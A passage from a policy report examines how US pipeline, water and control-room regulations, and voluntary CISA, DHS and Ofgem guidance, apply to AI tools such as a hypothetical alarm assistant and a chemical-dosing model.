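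TSA issued its first directive that month, using an emergency power that lets it skip public notice and comment. According to a notice in the Federal Register, operators had to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator who could be reached at any time, and look for gaps in their own practices. A second directive in July added specific protective measures, contingency planning and testing. TSA sent it directly to the operators and restricted its text from public disclosure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Issues Second Security Directive for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2021). The law firm put the maximum fine at $11,904 per violation, while a grid company can face a million dollars a day.

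Within weeks, GPA Midstream (2021) and other trade associations sent a joint letter criticising both the implementation of the second directive and the way TSA had developed it. They had worked with the agency for nearly two decades under what they called a structured oversight model. In slides from a meeting that October, published by PHMSA (2021), TSA replied that it had given the associations drafts, taken written comments, held conference calls and made changes where it thought them appropriate. Both accounts may be accurate, since commenting on a draft emergency order gives a company much less influence than ordinary rulemaking does.

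TSA relented a year later and announced a revised second directive that focused on performance instead of prescribing measures (TSA, 2022). Later versions have kept that approach.

The directives now form two series, Pipeline-2021-01 for the coordinator and incident reports and Pipeline-2021-02 for the security plan. The latest versions on TSA's published list are 01E and 02F, both effective May 3, 2025, and TSA still listed 02F as the newest in its series in January 2026. If they had the same one-year term as their predecessors, they would have expired in early May 2026 unless TSA renewed them. It probably did, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still counted TSA's pipeline directive among current federal regulations in July 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026).

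### What a designated operator must do

The directives cover about 100 of the more than 2,200 US pipeline operators. Those 100 carry 85% of the hazardous liquids and natural gas that move by pipeline. The table follows the text of 02E. *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the same kinds of measures in 02E's successor, 02F.

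| Duty | What the operator must do | Effect on the alarm assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Name critical systems | List systems whose compromise could disrupt operations; TSA can add to the list | The operator makes the first decision on whether it belongs |
| Separate networks | Describe every outside connection to OT, divide systems into zones and control traffic between them | Version B needs an outside connection; version A may not |
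| Control access | Limit each account to what it needs, and restrict shared accounts | Its account should read alarms but not send commands |
| Monitor | Look for intrusions, block unauthorised code and record unusual traffic | Monitoring could reveal version A contacting its vendor |
| Patch | Keep critical security patches current, on a timetable based on risk | The operator can allow time to test a new model |
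| Prepare for incidents | Keep a response plan and exercise at least two of its objectives each year | An exercise could include losing the assistant |
| Assess | Check a third of the plan each year and all of it within three years | The check covers its protection, not its advice |

The first five duties go into the Cybersecurity Implementation Plan, which TSA abbreviates to CIP (unrelated to NERC's CIP standards). Each year the operator must also get TSA's approval for a separate plan describing how it will assess those measures, and must then report the results. TSA doesn't approve the incident response plan but can demand to see it.

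TSA estimates that keeping these documents current takes each operator about 800 staff hours a year, worth roughly $75,000. That doesn't include the cost of the security measures.

Unlike most American utility rules, TSA's allow a contractor to share the liability. If the vendor's technicians install security patches on version A for the operator, they may be what TSA calls authorized representatives, and the vendor could then be liable for a missed patch. The operator alone is liable for the failures of a managed security provider, such as an outside firm that monitors the network, and neither arrangement makes anyone liable for a bad model.

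### The alarm assistant under the directives

Suppose a pump trips on a fuel pipeline and the controller receives dozens of alarms. An AI assistant attributes a fall in pressure to the pump and suggests restarting it. If the pressure fell because the pipe ruptured, restarting the pump would push more fuel out through the break.

The assistant counts as a Critical Cyber System if it could cause "operational disruption" when "compromised or exploited". The definition has no 15-minute limit like NERC's. It covers data and business services as well as equipment, so an operator couldn't exclude version B merely because it runs on someone else's servers. The alarm logs used for training might also qualify if altering them could lead to a disruption, though the directive doesn't mention training and an operator could reasonably disagree.

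The operator still has a good deal of control over which systems count as critical, because disruption means an interruption of "business critical functions" and the operator determines what those are. TSA can overrule the operator and require more systems on the list. But the definition only concerns systems that someone might compromise or exploit. If the assistant mistakes a rupture for a pump trip because of poor training examples, the error involves no attack and so doesn't make the assistant critical.

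For version B, TSA's approach is much easier to satisfy than NERC's. The operator would need to describe the connection to the vendor, control what crosses it, encrypt traffic that passes through the office network, and show that it can isolate the control system in an emergency. It wouldn't need background checks on the cloud provider's staff or a record of the settings on rented servers. TSA could refuse the plan if the protection looked weak, but meeting these conditions wouldn't prevent the vendor from replacing the model overnight.

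The patching rules also suit AI better than NERC's fixed deadlines do. If the vendor bundles a security fix with a new model, the operator can set a timetable that leaves time to replay old alarms through the model, though it must prioritize flaws that CISA lists as already exploited by attackers. The directive doesn't require the operator to run that test or to check a file's source before installing it.

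### When a new tool requires an amendment

An operator that installs an AI tool must request an amendment to its security plan if doing so permanently changes the policies, procedures or measures that TSA approved. A change is permanent if the operator intends it to last 45 days or more.

If Version A goes into an existing zone under existing access rules, the only change could be one more entry on the list of critical systems. The directive doesn't specify whether a longer list counts as a changed measure, so a cautious operator would probably file a request. Version B is a clearer case because it would usually need a new outside connection with new controls. The clearest case is an AI tool that does security work, such as detecting intruders, because the directive specifically mentions new capabilities for meeting its requirements.

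Even then, the operator doesn't need approval before it switches the tool on. It can file the request up to 50 days after the change takes effect, so version B could advise controllers for seven weeks before TSA learned of it. A 40-day trial in a live control room would need no request.

Monthly model updates would almost certainly not require a change to the approved plan, because they change the assistant but not the policies around it. A model that the vendor replaces after a month also wouldn't meet the 45-day test. Over a three-year assessment cycle, the operator could run about 36 versions of the assistant under the same approved plan.

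### The proposed permanent rule

In November 2024 TSA proposed a regulation that would make these requirements permanent. It would cover about 293 companies, including 115 pipeline operators, 73 freight railways and 34 passenger railways and transit agencies. The other 71 are bus companies, which would mainly have to report incidents. TSA estimated the total cost for all the companies at $2.14 billion over ten years.

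Each pipeline operator would compare its whole company's cybersecurity with a target profile every year. It would also need approved operational and assessment plans, much as it does now, and any third party carrying out the assessments would have to be independent. Operators would report incidents to CISA within 24 hours.

The proposal's largest additions would concern supply chains. The current 02 series has no equivalent of CIP-013, NERC's standard on vendor risk. The proposal would have operators include terms in new contracts requiring vendors to tell them about security incidents and confirmed vulnerabilities, and consider vendors' security when choosing between products. TSA also invited comments on whether new software for critical systems should have to meet CISA's Secure-by-Design and Secure-by-Default principles, which call on software makers to build security in and ship products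 with safe settings.

These terms would help the buyer of the alarm assistant if attackers broke into the vendor's servers, because the vendor would have to report the breach. They would help less if someone tampered with the developer's foundation model, because the vendor might not know and the terms don't require it to find out.

TSA had not made the rule final as of June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration's orders to cut regulation could delay it and affect its final scope. The *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) from DHS, TSA's parent department, lists three TSA actions planned for fiscal year 2026, which concern identity cards, drones and the vetting of transport workers. Pipeline operators therefore still work under emergency directives, more than five years after the emergency that prompted them.

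### Safety rules for the control room

PHMSA's control-room rules date from 2009 and come in two nearly identical versions, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 49 CFR 195.446 for hazardous liquids such as oil and petrol. Here too the operator writes its own procedures, but it doesn't need approval first. PHMSA or a state agency can ask for the procedures and inspect the records. Few provisions beyond those on controller fatigue apply to gas operators whose control rooms serve only distribution networks with fewer than 250,000 customer connections or transmission lines without a compressor station.

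Unlike the TSA directives, these rules apply whether a problem comes from an attack or a mistake. They cover what the controller sees and does, which an alarm assistant directly affects.

Pipeline operators must carry out a point-to-point verification when they add or move field equipment, or make other changes to equipment or SCADA displays that affect safety. Staff compare the display with the equipment in the field, for example by confirming that a valve shown as closed on the screen is the one that is closed. If an AI assistant adds a panel to the SCADA screen, this check could catch an alarm attached to the wrong pump, but it would not show whether the assistant tends to mistake leaks for pump trips. An update that changed only the model's weights might not trigger the check, because the display would look the same.

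**Alarms.** The operator needs a written alarm management plan, including a process to ensure that safety-related alarms are accurate and support safe operation. It must identify safety-related points with false or inhibited alarms every month, and verify the alarms' set-points and descriptions at least once a year. It must also review each controller's workload to ensure that controllers have enough time to analyse and respond to alarms.

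The workload review gives an operator a good reason to buy the assistant, and the accuracy requirement is the best basis in either regime for checking it. If the assistant rewrites an alarm's description or moves the alarm down the list, an inspector could argue that the operator's review should cover the result. The operator could answer that the original alarm was accurate and remained available. The wording allows both positions because PHMSA wrote it for alarms with fixed thresholds. Hiding an alarm would be harder to defend because it closely resembles inhibiting it.

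Controllers must train to recognise abnormal conditions, using a simulator or a tabletop exercise, and must practise responding to several that occur together or in sequence. An operator could easily include a scenario in which the AI assistant gives confident but wrong advice. The rules don't require one, although how controllers respond to such advice directly affects whether they are a real safeguard.

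Operators must coordinate changes that could affect the control room with its staff. The specific steps mostly concern physical changes to the pipeline, such as a new connection or a different flow pattern. The liquids rule also incorporates the change-management section of an industry practice, API RP 1168. A careful operator would treat a new model as a change to the control room and tell the controllers about it. Version B makes that difficult because the operator can't coordinate an update that the vendor hasn't announced.

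After a reportable accident, the operator must also review whether actions in the control room contributed and correct any deficiencies, including any in the SCADA system's configuration or performance. This review should show whether the assistant suggested the wrong restart, provided someone kept a record of what it displayed.

### Objections from operators and auditors

Industry often complains about duplication. At a GAO panel in July 2026, energy participants listed TSA's pipeline directives among federal rules they considered duplicative or conflicting, along with NERC's standards and the Department of Energy's incident form. The evidence is thin, since GAO attributed the point to "a few" participants, which in its usage means one or two, and both energy seats went to electricity associations. The Congressional Research Service notes that a pipeline facility at a port could eventually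 answer to TSA, the Coast Guard and CISA, but that nobody knows how many such facilities there would be. Most of this overlap concerns incident reports, so removing it would leave the security plan intact.

The flexible approach also confused operators at first. Three companies told TSA that their early plans, submitted between 2021 and 2023, often went through several revisions because they weren't sure what the agency required or how much detail it expected. TSA responded with one-to-one meetings and written answers to common questions, and every designated operator now has an approved plan. An operator describing an AI tool for the first time could have the same difficulty, because the directive has no guidance on what to write about a model.

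TSA treats the plans and assessment results as sensitive security information and won't publish what it collects. This is reasonable because the plans describe how each company protects its control system. But FERC's staff face a similar problem and still publish anonymous lessons from their audits, which is how the public learned that AI tools were spreading in protected grid networks. Unless TSA publishes something similar, outsiders can't tell whether any approved pipeline plan mentions AI, or whether TSA has ever sent one back because of it.

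### What neither agency checks about models

An operator could comply with both sets of rules without knowing which foundation model its assistant uses. The rules don't require a record of the model's provenance, an examination of the developer's training data, or a copy of the old weights to restore after a bad update. Joint government guidance on AI in operational technology discusses some of these risks, but it is voluntary.

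TSA inspectors could ask for a software inventory, and PHMSA inspectors could ask for the alarm management plan. Neither document has to include how often the assistant identifies the right cause or how its current version compares with last month's.

Leak detection on hazardous-liquid pipelines is an exception, because 49 CFR 195.444 requires software that detects leaks by analysing readings such as pressure and flow to follow API RP 1130, an industry practice that covers testing, record-keeping and controller training. A leak detector built on a trained model would probably have to meet the same requirement, but an alarm assistant that advised the controller to disregard the detector's warning would not.

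## Water: self-assessment by utilities, plan approval by states

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires larger water utilities to assess their own risks and certify that they have done so, but no agency approves their cybersecurity plans the way TSA approves a pipeline operator's. State agencies have much more power over treatment, because they approve changes to the plant and license its operators. An AI tool could therefore get a thorough review as treatment equipment but almost none as a computer system.

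### The case for leaving decisions to utilities

The United States has nearly 144,000 public water systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). About 49,500 of them are community systems, which serve the same homes all year. Some 81% of community systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and those systems supply only 7% of community-system customers. A detailed rule for every system would apply mostly to systems with few customers to share the cost.

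Utilities also know details of their own plants that a regulator doesn't. The operator of a river plant learns how quickly the water turns muddy after rain upstream and how much extra alum it then needs. A village that draws clean groundwater may add only chlorine. An AI dosing tool could be useful and risky at the river plant and pointless at the village plant, and the people who run the plants can judge that best.

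Many operators have very little time. In Cavendish, Vermont, two operators run both the water and wastewater systems (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, NPR). Some operators manage the risk by not buying the technology. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has deliberately kept remote-monitoring equipment out of his system because keeping it secure would take too much money, time and expertise. Requiring him to document a network he doesn't have would not make his system safer.

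Water systems also generally don't connect to one another, so a failure stays in one community, whereas a fault on the transmission grid can affect several states. Central review would create a security risk too, because if EPA collected every utility's list of weaknesses, an attacker could read them all by breaking into one place.

### What section 1433 requires

Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act applies to community water systems serving more than 3,300 people. In 2002, Congress first required these systems to assess their vulnerabilities, and it rewrote the requirement in 2018. Each utility must now assess its risks from attacks and natural hazards, including risks to "electronic, computer, or other automated systems". An AI tool connected to the plant seems clearly to be one of these. The utility must then write an emergency response plan based on the findings and review both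 the assessment and the plan every five years.

The utility sends EPA only a certification with its identity, the date and a statement that it has done the assessment. EPA doesn't approve the assessment, and the law sets no minimum level of security. The 2002 version of the law was stricter in one respect, because utilities had to send EPA the assessment itself.

The latest round of assessments ended on June 30, 2026, the certification deadline for utilities serving 3,301 to 49,999 people. The largest utilities had to certify by March 2025. A small city that certified in June 2026 and installs an AI tool that December may not have to review its assessment again until 2031.

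EPA can inspect a utility and ask for the documents. In a 2024 enforcement notice, EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of section 1433. It took at least 100 enforcement actions under the section between 2020 and 2024. The 70% may overstate the national problem if inspectors chose utilities they already doubted, but a certification is still weak evidence that a good assessment exists.

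EPA's inspector general looked at security more directly. In 2024 it examined 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities in 97 of them (9%), which together serve about 26.6 million people. That rate is far below 70%, but the two figures measure different things at different utilities. A utility can have incomplete paperwork and sound security, or the reverse.

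Reviewing every assessment might take less work than one would expect from the number of utilities. About 9,400 community systems are above the 3,300-person threshold. If each review took the 32 staff hours that TSA budgets for a pipeline plan, reviewing every system's assessment once every five years would occupy about 29 full-time staff. The harder part would probably be finding reviewers who understand both water treatment and computer security, and utilities would still have to pay to fix any problems the reviewers found.

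### EPA's attempt to use state inspections

State inspectors visit community water systems about every three years for a sanitary survey, an on-site check of the equipment, treatment and operation. In March 2023 EPA issued a memorandum that interpreted the existing rules as requiring inspectors to evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology as well. The memorandum would have extended cybersecurity checks to the small systems that section 1433 leaves out, using visits that inspectors already made.

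Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that EPA had skipped the procedure federal law requires for a new rule and had stretched the sanitary survey beyond what Congress authorised. A federal appeals court paused the memorandum in July 2023, and EPA withdrew it that October, before any court had decided whether the agency had the power it claimed.

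Whether the inspections would have worked is a separate question from whether they were legal. The Congressional Research Service reports doubts about whether expertise in water systems extends to cybersecurity, and a surveyor who knows filters and pumps may not recognise a badly configured firewall. But most of the questions EPA wanted surveyors to ask were simple, such as whether anyone had changed the default passwords.

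EPA has kept a checklist of such questions as voluntary guidance, which it published in the same month as the memorandum (EPA, 2023) and revised in August 2024. Any utility may use it, and larger ones can use it to cover cybersecurity in their section 1433 assessments. Two of the questions are whether the utility's contracts require vendors to report security incidents and vulnerabilities within a set time, and whether the utility considers security when choosing what to buy.

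Other questions cover changes to software. EPA recommends that utilities record the original and current settings of critical equipment, including software versions, let only administrators install new programs, and keep tested backups. A utility that did this for version A of the alarm assistant would know which release it was running and could probably go back to the previous one. For version B, the vendor would hold most of those records.

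The guidance has a section on AI but no checklist question about it. EPA lists reasons an AI tool could fail at a water utility, including poor training, unexpected inputs, staff who don't understand the tool and attackers who feed it corrupt data. It then refers utilities to other agencies' guidance and to a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The attacks of July 2026

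On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers struck the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant went offline after its pump stopped working. The city asked residents to save water while it drew on a storage tank. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually.

Other cities had similar trouble, according to The Hacker News (2026). Plymouth lost cellular communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations and switched to manual operation. The attack affected automated controls in South St. Paul and Maple Plain, but both cities kept services running. McLaughlin also reported outages in New Jersey and Michigan, and a brief boil-water advisory in Clayton County, Georgia, after a pump station failed. The FBI confirmed attacks in at least seven states. TechRadar's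 *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July* (2026) gives a larger count for the whole month.

US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably responsible, several officials said, according to *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). As of mid-August, the government had not officially blamed anyone.

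The attackers used simple methods against devices that utilities had left open to the internet without extra protection, some still using the manufacturer's password. EPA's checklist covers both weaknesses but is voluntary, and Braham is too small for section 1433 to have required an assessment.

The attacks also weaken the argument that a water failure stays local. Braham and Clayton County share no pipes, but both had trouble within the same few days, apparently because utilities across the country use the same kinds of equipment. Towns that bought the same AI dosing tool would also share a weakness, like the small grid companies that use the same alarm assistant.

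Braham recovered quickly because its staff could still run the pump without the automation, which is a good reason for small utilities to keep manual controls and practise using them, whatever software they buy. Some researchers want to defend the equipment with more automation. McLaughlin reports that Vanderbilt University has a project, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to train AI agents to protect water control systems from attackers in real time. Such an agent might need the power to block commands on the control network, and no federal water rule would require anyone to test it first.

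### Bills in Congress

On August 7, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (S. 5368), which went to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. E&E News, in a story excerpted by the Water Education Foundation, called the bill a second attempt at what EPA tried in 2023, this time with authority that Congress would provide.

The *Water Cyber Shield Act* would have EPA write baseline cybersecurity standards for public water systems of all sizes, and EPA could vary the standards by risk and capacity. Utilities serving more than 3,300 people would submit the cybersecurity parts of their assessments and emergency plans to EPA, or to a state that took over the reviews, and the reviewer could reject them. These documents would be exempt from public-records requests. Inspectors would visit a representative sample of systems each year. The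 bill would authorise $300 million a year each for drinking water and wastewater systems through fiscal year 2032.

This would remove the main weakness of section 1433, since someone outside the utility would read part of the assessment. But the bill doesn't mention AI and places no duties on software suppliers. Their only role is a seat on EPA's advisory committee for a company that provides cybersecurity services. The bill also defines an incident as a malicious act or suspicious event, so an AI tool choosing a bad dose because of poor training data would not count. EPA could still write standards on vendors or software updates, and an AI tool on the control network would have to meet them like any other program.

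A Senate committee reported the Water Resources Development Act, S. 4949, to the full Senate on July 15, before the attacks, although the bill is sometimes grouped with the responses to them. It offers money and training without new security requirements. *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing organisation, notes that the committee vote was unanimous and that provisions could still change.

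The bill would widen a $25 million-a-year resilience programme to cover cybersecurity and pay for training. It would also authorise $15 million a year for "digital infrastructure technology" at publicly owned utilities in rural areas or places short of water, according to a summary by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. That money could conceivably help a small town buy an AI tool, depending on how EPA applied the term. The summary includes no requirement to check the tool and no duties for suppliers. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, reports that the bill would bring AI companies into federally funded water research as partners, which wouldn't regulate their products.

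The House version, H.R. 9497, deals mainly with Army Corps of Engineers projects such as dredging and levees. House leaders listed it for a vote in the week of September 14, 2026. At that point neither version was law.

Instead of direct EPA regulation, several utility associations support an independent body that would write cybersecurity standards under EPA's oversight, much as NERC writes the grid's standards under FERC's. This could bring people who run water plants into the drafting. The new standards would have the same gap as the CIP standards described earlier, unless they covered the accuracy of software as well as its protection. In a letter to Congress after the attacks, AWWA also backed a bill to add cybersecurity to the Department of Agriculture's Circuit Rider Program, which sends experts to help rural utilities with everyday problems. These visits may help a town with two operators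 more than a new standard would.

### What states approve

Most states run the federal drinking-water programme themselves, often through the health department, as in Minnesota and New York, and elsewhere through an environmental agency. To keep this responsibility, a state must review the design of new or substantially modified plants. An engineer submits plans, state staff check that the plant could meet drinking-water limits, and the utility waits for approval before it builds.

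Adding a chemical or replacing a filter normally requires this review. Whether new software does is less clear. If a program starts choosing how much alum an existing pump adds, no pipe or tank has changed. States can reasonably differ on whether that is a modification, and a utility that is unsure would do well to ask its state before signing a contract.

States also license plant operators. Licences are graded by the size and complexity of the plant, and applicants need experience and must pass an exam. Each plant must have a properly licensed person in charge, who is responsible for the water even if software suggested the chemical dose. The exams mostly test treatment, sampling and arithmetic, and probably few ask how a trained model can fail.

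The most detailed rules on automation come from the Ten States Standards, written jointly by Ontario and ten states around the Great Lakes and upper Mississippi. Some member states treat the standards as binding, others as a guide, and several states outside the group use them too. The standards include a policy on running surface-water plants automatically with nobody on site. The policy was written for conventional control systems, but it applies surprisingly well to a tool that sets doses.

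| Step | What the utility must do | What it would reveal about a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering report | List every critical function, its alarms and the conditions that shut the plant down | What the model controls, though not how it decides |
| Automatic shutdown | Stop the plant on any major alarm, with no automatic restart | A bad dose, if a sensor can detect its effect |
| Manual control | Keep every treatment function operable by hand | Nothing, but it gives staff a way to take over |
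| Demonstration | Run the system for at least six months with a licensed operator on duty, and resolve the problems found | How the model performs in the conditions of those months |
| Challenge tests | Test each critical component, including the alarms | Whether the safeguards respond, not whether doses are right |
| Continuing checks | Visit the plant daily and test communications and controls weekly | Unusual doses, if the operator looks for them |

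A licensed operator must also be on call at all times, close enough to reach the plant within a reasonable time.

Some states have added their own cybersecurity rules. New Jersey requires utilities with more than 500 connections to have a cybersecurity programme. In July 2025 New York's health department proposed requiring community systems that serve more than 3,300 people to run a cybersecurity programme, train their operators and report incidents within 24 hours. Systems serving more than 50,000 would also have to monitor their networks. These requirements go well beyond section 1433, but like the Schiff bill they address attacks rather than bad advice from AI tools.

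### The alarm assistant at a water plant

Suppose a city of 40,000 installs the alarm assistant in its water control room. A pump fails at night, pressure drops, and low-water alarms arrive from several tanks. The assistant identifies the failed pump and suggests starting a spare.

The city should include the assistant in its section 1433 assessment, but if it certified the assessment in June 2026, it could wait until the next review, by which time the vendor would have sent about 60 monthly updates. EPA would not know the city had the assistant unless an inspector asked. Version B would be easier to adopt here than under NERC's standards or TSA's directives, because no federal water rule requires the city to place the vendor's servers inside a security perimeter or describe the connection in an approved plan.

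The state would probably not review the purchase either, because the assistant does not treat water. This changes if the plant runs unattended, because the state would have approved unattended operation on the understanding that certain alarms reach the operator on call. If the assistant groups those alarms before they go to the operator's phone, it has changed something the state relied on. The utility should then ask for a new review, and it could keep sending the original alarms by a separate route that the assistant can't affect.

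The weekly checks would also help. An operator could trigger a known alarm, ideally after every update, and confirm that it still reaches the phone. This wouldn't prove that the assistant ranks alarms sensibly in a storm, but it would catch the worst failure, in which an important alarm never arrives.

### A tool that sets chemical doses

A tool that chooses the alum dose affects the water directly. Too little alum leaves fine particles that can carry parasites past the filters, while too much wastes money and can make the water harder to filter. Operators traditionally find the dose with a jar test, in which they stir different amounts into samples of raw water to see which sample clears best. A trained model would predict the dose from readings such as cloudiness, temperature and acidity.

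If the tool only recommends a dose, as in the Xylem wastewater pilot, the licensed operator still decides. The state may see no need to review it, and section 1433 does not require the utility to compare the tool's recommendations with jar tests. A careful utility would make the comparison anyway, especially after heavy rain, when the water is most likely to differ from the model's training examples.

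A state has much better reason to require a review once the tool sets the dose itself. If the plant also runs unattended, the Ten States policy would apply in the states that follow it. The policy's six-month demonstration would be a more serious test of the tool than anything in the CIP standards or the pipeline rules, but a trial from May to October would miss the spring snowmelt and winter, when cold water makes alum less effective. If the vendor updated the model every month, the trial would cover six slightly different versions, and the plant would start unattended operation with one the trial hadn't tested. A state could deal with both problems by requiring a full-year trial and freezing the model, but the policy doesn't explicitly require either.

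Water has another safeguard that an alarm assistant on the grid lacks, because staff and sensors test the product continually. Federal rules limit the cloudiness of filtered water, and most filtration plants must stay at or below 0.3 units in 95% of each month's readings. The limit applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network chose the dose. This is probably the best argument against a special AI rule for water treatment. If the tool doses badly, cloudiness should rise at the filters, usually within hours, and an alarm can stop the plant before much of the water leaves it. The utility can also program fixed upper and lower limits into the dosing pump's controller, so that the model can't go outside them.

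The safeguard is weaker for harms that sensors at the plant don't measure. Utilities generally test for chlorination by-products every few months and for lead in customers' homes every six months to three years. A tool that cut chemical costs by slightly changing the water's acidity could make old pipes release more lead while cloudiness readings stayed normal. For chemical doses that affect corrosion, a long trial with extra sampling in homes would be more useful than a longer list of alarms.

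State approval also depends on the judgment of the people who give it. In 2014, state regulators let Flint, Michigan, switch to river water without the treatment that keeps pipes from corroding. Lead got into the drinking water, and the state was slow to accept the evidence. Regulators made that mistake with a well-understood chemical treatment, which is far easier to review than a trained model.

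## The case for voluntary guidance and purchase contracts

Few American utility rules require anyone to find out which model an AI tool uses, or to check that a new version gives good answers. A utility can still ask the vendor about both and write the responses into its purchase contract. Several government agencies have published voluntary guidance on what to ask.

### Why guidance may work better than a rule

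Agencies can write guidance faster than rules. TSA proposed its permanent pipeline rule in November 2024 and still hadn't finished it in June 2026. By then Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, had published the second edition of *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), a year after the first. Ofgem added material on transparency as energy companies took up more agentic systems.

Ofgem also argues that prescriptive rules would have to account for every eventuality, which is very hard when a technology develops this fast. That is a good argument against a rule listing approved types of model, but a weaker one against a simple procedural rule, since a regulator could require vendors to announce model changes without knowing what the next model will look like.

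Mistakes in guidance also do less damage than mistakes in binding standards, because a utility can immediately choose another approach if it finds a recommendation unsuitable. CIP-007's patching deadline suits AI tools badly, but utilities must comply with it until NERC and FERC amend the standard.

The best argument for purchase contracts is probably that they can bind vendors. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a group of control-system suppliers working with Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, points out that sector regulations typically bind the owners and operators of equipment, not its suppliers. The same suppliers sell to every sector, including the many that have no regulator. A contract can impose duties on a vendor in any sector, and a rural cooperative outside FERC's authority can sign one as easily as a large transmission company can.

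### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed advice for control rooms is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several technology companies, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, contributed. The document focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, and sets out four principles.

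The first is to understand AI, including how it fails. A model can become less accurate as the plant changes around it, and false alarms can distract operators. Staff who rely on a tool for years may forget how to run the equipment without it. CISA recommends training operators to check the tool's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear, and teaching them what to do when the output is wrong.

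The second principle is to consider whether the utility needs AI at all. An established tool may do the job with less complexity, and the NSA's summary of the guidance (2025) advises using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. CISA gives a fictional example of a company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing a product, the company sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. Targets like these give a buyer a performance standard to hold the vendor to, which the CIP standards and TSA's directives don't provide.

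The same principle applies to connections. CISA prefers designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing access to it. With version B of the alarm assistant, the utility could send alarms out through a one-way link and show the vendor's suggestions on a separate screen. That would be less convenient, but an attacker who broke into the vendor's servers couldn't use the connection to reach the breakers.

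Under the third principle, on governance and assurance, a utility decides who is responsible for the tool and tests it away from live equipment, using more realistic test systems as confidence grows. The utility also sets thresholds below which it returns to the non-AI method. CISA concedes that current international technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems, and that audits can be harder because a model's decisions are difficult to trace.

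The fourth principle is oversight and fail-safes. Utilities should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and plan how to bypass a tool that fails. CISA also tells operators to compare false positives with how often real events occur, because rare events make an accurate-sounding detector unreliable. Suppose a fault detector checks 10,000 readings a day, two of which show real faults, and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so about 98% of its warnings would be wrong even if it caught both faults.

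### What it tells operators to ask vendors

CISA tells operators to "demand transparency and security considerations" from the companies that supply their control equipment. The table compares CISA's advice with what the buyer of the alarm assistant would want to know.

| Subject | What CISA recommends | What the buyer might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Get explicit details of the AI features, and clarify the supply chain of the models, such as where they run | Whether anyone altered the developer's model before the vendor used it |
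| Data | Find out where the utility's training data sits and how the vendor uses it; set a policy on location, encryption and storage | What was in the developer's own training data |
| Components | Ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM) | Which datasets went into the model, unless the vendor adds them |
| Updates | Ask whether the product works on site or without a constant connection to the vendor; keep control over switching AI features on and off | When the vendor will replace the model, and how the new one differs |

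CISA asks vendors to disclose any sign that the AI "can provide improper advice or take inappropriate action". This request goes further than the contract terms in TSA's proposed rule, which cover security incidents and vulnerabilities. If the alarm vendor discovered that its assistant often mistakes a ruptured pipe for a tripped pump, such a term would require it to tell its customers, even though no attacker was involved.

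CISA's guidance is weakest on updates. It recommends validating models regularly and testing AI systems before production, but its list of what operators should demand from vendors omits advance notice of a new model and the right to refuse one. An operator who followed the list exactly could switch the assistant off after a bad update but would have no contractual right to return to the previous version.

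CISA is unusually firm about language models, warning that they can produce plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Safety here means physical safety, such as keeping pressure within limits. CISA expects language models to be used mainly in business systems, perhaps on data exported from the control network, and predictive models to be used closer to the equipment.

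The alarm assistant makes no decisions, so a vendor could argue that the warning doesn't apply. But during a storm an operator may read only the top few of several hundred alarms, and the assistant chooses which ones those are. CISA doesn't settle whether choosing what an operator sees first counts as making a safety decision. For alarms that protect people, a cautious utility would assume it does and keep them on a display the assistant can't rearrange.

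### Homeland Security, NIST and Ofgem

In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to spread responsibility more widely with its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which set out voluntary tasks for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. For example, the framework asked developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, and operators to monitor how AI performed and share the results.

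An advisory board created under the since-revoked 2023 executive order on AI helped write the framework. Because the framework was voluntary, revoking the order removed no duties. The joint guidance keeps part of the idea, with CISA telling operators to agree on responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator. But it addresses operators, so it's now up to them to get commitments from the other parties.

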